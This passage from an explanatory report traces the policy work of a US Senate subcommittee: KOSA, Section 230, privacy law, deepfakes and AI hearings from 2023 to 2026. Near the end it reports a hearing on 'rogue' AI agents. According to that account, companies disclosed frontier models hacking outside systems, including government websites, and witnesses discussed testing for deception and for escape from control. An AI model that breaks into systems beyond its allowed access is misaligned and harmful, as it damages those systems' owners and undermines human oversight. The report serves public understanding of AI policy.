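- Lanier wanted Section 230 repealed, or at least an exception for children and for algorithmic design. She also asked that any federal law be a "floor, not a ceiling", leaving stronger state laws and lawsuits intact.
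- Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son Mason died after attempting a choking challenge, asked Congress to pass KOSA. She said YouTube had recommended the challenge to him unprompted.
- Mary Graw Leary, a law professor and former prosecutor, wanted to keep only the part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they remove harmful material.
- Bridgette Norring, whose 19-year-old son Devin died after taking a fentanyl-laced pill bought through Snapchat, asked for KOSA, a reform of Section 230, rules for chatbots, and a duty on platforms to report drug dealing to the police.

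KOSA would not change Section 230. At the hearing, Blumenthal told the parents not to let House leaders confuse the two.

### What KOSA would do

The current Senate bill, S. 1748, covers social networks, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use. It explicitly includes virtual reality environments and defines a minor as anyone under 17.

Its central provision is a duty of care that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent and reduce certain harms when they design features that increase minors' use. These include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, severe harassment, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. Depression and anxiety count only if they are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. The duty applies where a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and would agree that the feature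 contributed to it.

The bill would also require platforms to let minors limit who can contact them, turn off personalised recommendations, and restrict features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The most protective settings would be the default. Parents would get tools to manage a child's privacy settings, restrict purchases, and see and limit time spent on the platform. These tools would be on by default for children under 13. The bill does not require platforms to verify ages.

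The Federal Trade Commission would enforce all of this. State attorneys general could sue over the specific requirements but not over the duty of care. Parents would gain no new right to sue, although the May witnesses wanted that most.

The bill also might not have helped in the two deaths described at the hearing. Devin Norring was too old for its protections. Mason Bogard was young enough, but its list of harms does not mention dangerous challenges, so his family might have had to rely on the controls over recommendations.

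### The free-speech objection

Critics argue that a platform cannot reduce the risk of eating disorders, for example, without judging what its users say about food and bodies. To avoid penalties, it may hide lawful and useful posts, including ones that help people recover. Courts have taken such concerns seriously. A federal court blocked a California law that would have required age-appropriate design, and Roll Call noted that federal courts had been more receptive to age verification than to design rules.

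Blumenthal replied that KOSA regulates products, and that nobody claims First Amendment protection for a car with a defective steering wheel. The bill also does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for material, and it bars enforcement based on the viewpoint of protected speech.

The product argument works well for autoplay and late-night notifications, which a platform can change without looking at what any post says. It is weaker for recommendations, because choosing which posts to show is close to what an editor does. Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law & Economics objected to the verdicts for a similar reason, saying they recast core features of social media as defective products (ICLE, 2026). The appeals may help settle how far courts accept the product argument, though the Los Angeles case rests on California negligence law, not a statute like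 KOSA.

### The House version and the bill's status

The House has its own bill with the same name. Blumenthal called it "watered-down shadow legislation".

| Issue | Senate bill (S. 1748) | House bill (as introduced in December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies and procedures to address listed harms |
| Mental health | Covers eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use and some depression and anxiety | Not among the listed harms |
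| State laws | Overrides only those that conflict, and lets states protect minors more strongly | Overrides state laws that relate to its provisions |

The last difference may matter most to families, because both March verdicts came from state courts. Norring asked Congress to make sure that even the Senate version did not endanger states' or victims' rights.

The subcommittee could not advance KOSA because the bill is under the jurisdiction of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. In May 2026, the bill had 75 co-sponsors but had not advanced. Bogard said Cruz had just promised a markup. Blackburn blamed the delay on lobbying, and said Meta and Google had hired one lobbyist for every six members of Congress. KOSA was also part of her stalled package with the White House. Like the NO FAKES Act, it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the Congress ends.

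### How far this work reached AI

AI came up mainly in connection with Meta's chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one sample reply, the chatbot told a shirtless boy that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

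Klobuchar wrote to Meta that month with nine other senators. Blackburn and Blumenthal had already written in April about chatbots having sensual conversations with children. At the September hearing, Hawley displayed the rules on a poster, and several senators asked the two researchers about them. Neither witness was surprised, but they could add little because Sattizahn had never worked on the chatbot team and both had left before Meta's current push into generative AI. Hawley held a separate hearing on chatbots in his own subcommittee.

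KOSA would probably cover a chatbot built into Instagram, as a feature of a covered platform, if it leads minors to use Instagram more. It probably would not cover a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT, because the bill's definition of an online platform depends on users sharing material with one another. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, endorsed KOSA shortly before the May 2026 hearing. The New Mexico judge's August order also limits how Meta's chatbots may interact with children, which the subcommittee could not do.

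### A national privacy law

The hearing on 30 July 2025, which was the source of the footage in the Klobuchar deepfake, considered whether the United States should have one general law on personal data. Federal law covers only particular kinds of data, such as health records, and about twenty states have broader laws of their own. Tennessee's law took effect that July, and Minnesota's the day after the hearing.

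Two of the five witnesses represented business: Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance and Paul Martino of the Main Street Privacy Coalition. The others were Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group; Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank; and Samuel Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

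The business groups want a federal law to replace the state ones, so that companies have a single set of rules. EPIC wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, since a weak national law could otherwise take away protections people already have. Business groups also want only regulators to enforce the law, because class actions can be ruinous even when a violation is technical. EPIC wants individuals to be able to sue, because regulators can pursue only a few cases. The same two disputes helped defeat bipartisan privacy bills in 2022 and 2024. The laws in Blackburn's and Klobuchar's states leave enforcement to the state attorney general, as business groups prefer.

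The danger from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, had become more urgent six weeks earlier. On 14 June, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator and former speaker of the state House, and her husband at their home. Investigators said the suspect had notebooks listing websites that sell people's addresses and other details. A general right to have data deleted would be of limited use against these sites because people often don't know which brokers have their information.

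That September, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill restricting the sale of such details, but Cruz objected. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, which leaves much of the enforcement to the states. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). That case was separate from the one on child safety.

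## How does its AI agenda differ from the Blumenthal–Hawley years?

Under Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee questioned the heads of AI companies and tried to design a general law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Under Blackburn and Klobuchar, it held no hearing on frontier AI and concentrated on narrower harms, mainly to performers, children and people whose data is held by companies. Hawley continued to examine AI through two other subcommittees he chaired.

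### The hearings of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal held at least eight hearings in two years, according to official pages such as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) and *Big Hacks & Big Tech* (2024). Six were part of a series called "Oversight of A.I."

| Date | Subject | Main witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry |
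| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislation | Brad Smith of Microsoft; William Dally of Nvidia; Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor |
| 7 November 2023 | Social media and teenagers (outside the series) | Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee |
| 10 January 2024 | Journalism | The heads of Condé Nast and two media trade groups; a journalism professor |
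| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | The heads of three AI companies; New Hampshire's secretary of state |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google |
| 19 November 2024 | Chinese hacking (outside the series) | Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, among others |

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice, trained on his speeches, reading remarks written by ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that the companies were then open to regulation. Altman suggested that the government might license models above a certain level of capability, and he agreed when Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with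 us to regulate them".

The witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. IBM's Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risks were greatest, and did not think the country needed a new agency. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level agency, and he wanted independent scientists to test systems before release, much as clinical trials test drugs. Montgomery's approach suits harms that depend on context, such as bias in a hiring tool, but it suits general-purpose models less well because their developers can't foresee every use.

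The July hearing went further into catastrophic risk. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the senators and witnesses for a "substantive discussion of existential risks".

By September 2024 the subcommittee was hearing from people who had left AI companies, as the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) shows. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, reports that these witnesses told senators Congress could still change the industry's direction.

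### The framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for an AI law on 8 September 2023, four days before their third AI hearing. The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, has five parts:

- **Licensing:** Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.
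- **Liability:** The oversight body and private individuals could take action against companies whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. Section 230 would not protect AI. Congress would also prohibit explicit deepfakes of real people, AI-made child sexual abuse material and election interference.
- **Export limits:** The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights.
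- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers access to data. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Providers would watermark deepfakes, and a public database would record serious failures.
- **Consumer protection:** People would learn when AI was making an important decision about them and could ask for a human review. They would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

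The licensing plan combined Altman's approach with Montgomery's by covering both powerful models and risky uses. But the framework did not define "sophisticated" or specify whether federal rules would replace state ones, so senators could support it without resolving either question.

At the September hearing, Smith, speaking for Microsoft, endorsed licences and an independent agency. Nvidia's Dally was less supportive. He thought existing law already covered many uses of AI and called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". He also argued that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development, which, if true, would weaken the case for export limits. Nvidia had a direct interest in that argument because it sells the chips that such limits restrict.

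### What became of the framework

Blumenthal told the same hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported a more modest aim of a detailed proposal by then. Congress never enacted the framework. In April 2024 Hawley criticised Senate leaders for not bringing AI bills to the floor, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024).

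Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, set up a separate process of nine closed-door forums on AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that this secrecy helped defeat the AI bills of those years because neither the press nor the public understood what the bills would do. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Blumenthal and Hawley's plan also failed, even though they worked in public with famous witnesses, which weakens the secrecy argument.

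Parts of the framework survived as separate proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal have since written bills on testing advanced AI and on children's use of chatbots. The clearest example of a framework proposal becoming federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act's ban on explicit deepfakes.

### The two periods compared

| | Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023–24 | Blackburn and Klobuchar, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | At least eight, six with AI in the title | Five, one with AI in the title |
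| Subjects | Frontier AI, journalism, elections, children on social media, Chinese hacking | Deepfakes, personal data, children's safety, phone records |
| Large AI developers that testified | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM | Google only, through YouTube's head of music policy |
| Main proposals | The AI framework, a ban on deceptive election deepfakes, an end to Section 230 protection for AI, KOSA | The NO FAKES Act and KOSA |
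| Fate | None became law, though the Senate passed KOSA | None has become law; the NO FAKES Act cleared committee but met an objection on the floor, and KOSA has stalled |

The later agenda was closer to the earlier one than the table makes it appear. Béjar's testimony in November 2023 covered mostly the same subjects as the Meta researchers' testimony two years later. Blackburn said then that Instagram's leaders had made "a conscious decision" to ignore his advice (Senator Blackburn's office, 2023).

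The hearing on election deepfakes came three months after New Hampshire voters received robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice. The state's secretary of state testified, along with companies that detect or generate synthetic media (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Blumenthal used the hearing to promote several bills, including an early draft of the NO FAKES Act (Akin, *Senate Judiciary Committee Explores Deepfakes*, 2024). The January hearing on journalism (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024) considered whether AI companies should pay local news organisations for their work, a question Klobuchar had already raised with Altman.

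The subcommittee's agenda no longer includes regulating AI models in general. The NO FAKES Act may have got further than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework partly because it is much narrower. It would create one right, with exceptions that its sponsors could negotiate clause by clause, whereas the framework would have created a regulator for an industry.

### Where scrutiny of frontier AI went

In 2025 Hawley became chair of Judiciary's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. On 16 September, a week after the privacy subcommittee's hearing on Meta, he heard from parents who said AI chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. He and Blumenthal then wrote a bill that would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots are sexually explicit or coerce young people into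 suicide or violence. The full committee approved the bill unanimously, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

Two hearings in 2026 dealt with AI and personal data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026) covers the first, held on 4 August, about companies that use AI to set individual prices. The witnesses included a union lawyer, a former chief data officer of Visa and a marketing professor. At the second, on 23 September, Hawley examined Flock's cameras. Police can use AI to search the cameras' billions of images. A Florida woman, Lindsey Isaacs, said she had been wrongly accused of causing a fatal crash because of an image of her car taken far from the scene. Hawley had invited the heads of Flock and three other surveillance companies, but none testified (Roll Call's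 *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026)).

Hawley took up frontier AI in the Homeland Security committee's subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its hearing on 30 September 2026 was about "rogue" AI agents, systems that act on their own and break into other computers. By then, AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their frontier models hacked outside systems, including government websites. These incidents make Dally's 2023 reassurance look too confident, though they do not show that AI has permanently escaped human control.

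Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was working with Congress in other ways, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley heard from researchers and lawyers, whose proposals were more specific than most of those in 2023:

- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout a model's development. He also wanted companies to keep readable logs of models' reasoning.
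- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wanted companies to give third parties their incident logs and disclose how much computing power they devote to controlling their models.
- Paul Ohm, a law professor, wanted victims of attacks by AI agents to be able to sue under the federal hacking law. He also wanted developers to be strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

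Ohm's proposals address a real gap, because hacking is a crime of intent and prosecutors may struggle to prove that anyone intended what an agent did. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act with civil and criminal penalties for developers. Hawley himself describes a standard narrower than strict liability, under which developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

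Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. The act would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Department of Energy before deployment, for tests of whether they could be turned into weapons or escape control, and would penalize companies that refused. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the department would also use the results to recommend how the government should oversee AI in the long run.

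This bill is the closest successor to the 2023 licensing plan. It keeps testing before release but assigns it to an existing department, and it postpones designing a permanent system until there is evidence to base it on. That makes it easier to defend than the framework but delays the hardest decisions. It has not become law. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". These fall short of the enforceable rules Hawley and Blumenthal wanted.

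### Blackburn, Klobuchar and state AI laws

The subcommittee's two leaders took positions on AI law in general, mostly outside their own hearings. Their biggest test was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

In May 2025 the House passed the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement for that month's deepfake hearing, the consumer group Public Citizen urged Blackburn and Klobuchar to reject AI deregulation. Blackburn objected to the moratorium at the hearing, but at the end of June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It would shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

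The condition could have nullified the exceptions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act deliberately burdens some AI companies, and a court would have had to decide how much burden was too much. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, saying the language did not protect the people who most needed it. She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis casting the only vote against it.

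The moratorium was bound to fail once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote is good evidence that senators would not suspend state laws with nothing to replace them, but it does little to show that all 99 who voted for removal opposed preemption.

Blackburn herself did not oppose overriding state law. At the May 2023 hearing she had complained that Congress had never set a national privacy standard that did so. In December 2025 she outlined the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a single set of federal rules for AI, and she published a draft in March 2026. The draft was much broader than anything her subcommittee had examined. AI developers would owe users a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The largest developers would have to manage catastrophic risks and report on them to the government. The Energy Department would run a programme like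 the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The package also included KOSA and the NO FAKES Act and would end Section 230.

In return, the bill would override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, such as the one California passed in 2025, and most state laws on digital replicas. It would leave general law, such as negligence, in place. So Blackburn was prepared to give up state rules if Congress replaced them with federal ones, which the moratorium did not do. The bill has not become law. By June 2026 she was negotiating a smaller package with the White House, but that stalled too.

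Klobuchar also voted to remove the moratorium. Her sponsorship of the NO FAKES Act suggests that she accepts some preemption of state law when Congress creates a federal right, since that bill limits new state laws on replicas but spares many older ones. On AI safety, her main proposal was a 2023 bill with John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who later became majority leader. It would have required companies to assess the risks of AI used for important decisions and to self-certify that the most critical systems met federal standards. This was a lighter approach than licensing because companies would not have needed a regulator's permission before release. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

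### Why did the agenda change?

Jurisdiction explains little of the difference. Frontier AI fits awkwardly into a privacy subcommittee's remit, but Blumenthal took it up anyway, and even a subcommittee responsible for the census could hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

There is much better evidence that the chair's own priorities shaped the agenda. At the May 2023 hearing, whose subject she did not choose, Blackburn spent most of her time on musicians and personal data. She had asked ChatGPT for a song that sounded like Garth Brooks, and she wanted Altman to promise not to train on artists' work or use their voices without consent. He said that creators deserved control but made no such promise. She also said people should own their "virtual you", a phrase that reappeared in the title of her July 2025 hearing. Klobuchar asked about local news and elections that day. She had asked ChatGPT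 to write a post about queues at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the post directed voters to a made-up address.

Tennessee's music industry helps explain the deepfake hearing. Blackburn told Altman that her state had the best creative community on earth, and her best-known witness in May 2025 was a country singer. But music does not explain the hearings on Meta, data privacy or phone records, and senators from states with much smaller music industries also sponsored the NO FAKES Act.

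The companies' position had also changed. In May 2025 Altman and Smith, who had both supported licensing in 2023, asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). This may have made it harder to get chief executives to testify, but it would not have prevented a hearing. Blumenthal's witnesses at a 2024 hearing were former employees and outside experts, and Hawley held a hearing without Altman in 2026.

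The change in agenda fits the timing of Hawley's move, when the subcommittee lost its most persistent Republican critic of AI companies as a leader. He and Blumenthal remained members but could no longer set its agenda. Given Hawley's later record, it is a reasonable guess that he would have continued the frontier AI hearings as chair. The campaigns for governor may also have drawn Blackburn and Klobuchar towards subjects closer to voters' daily lives, but this is conjecture, and both had worked on those subjects long before they ran.
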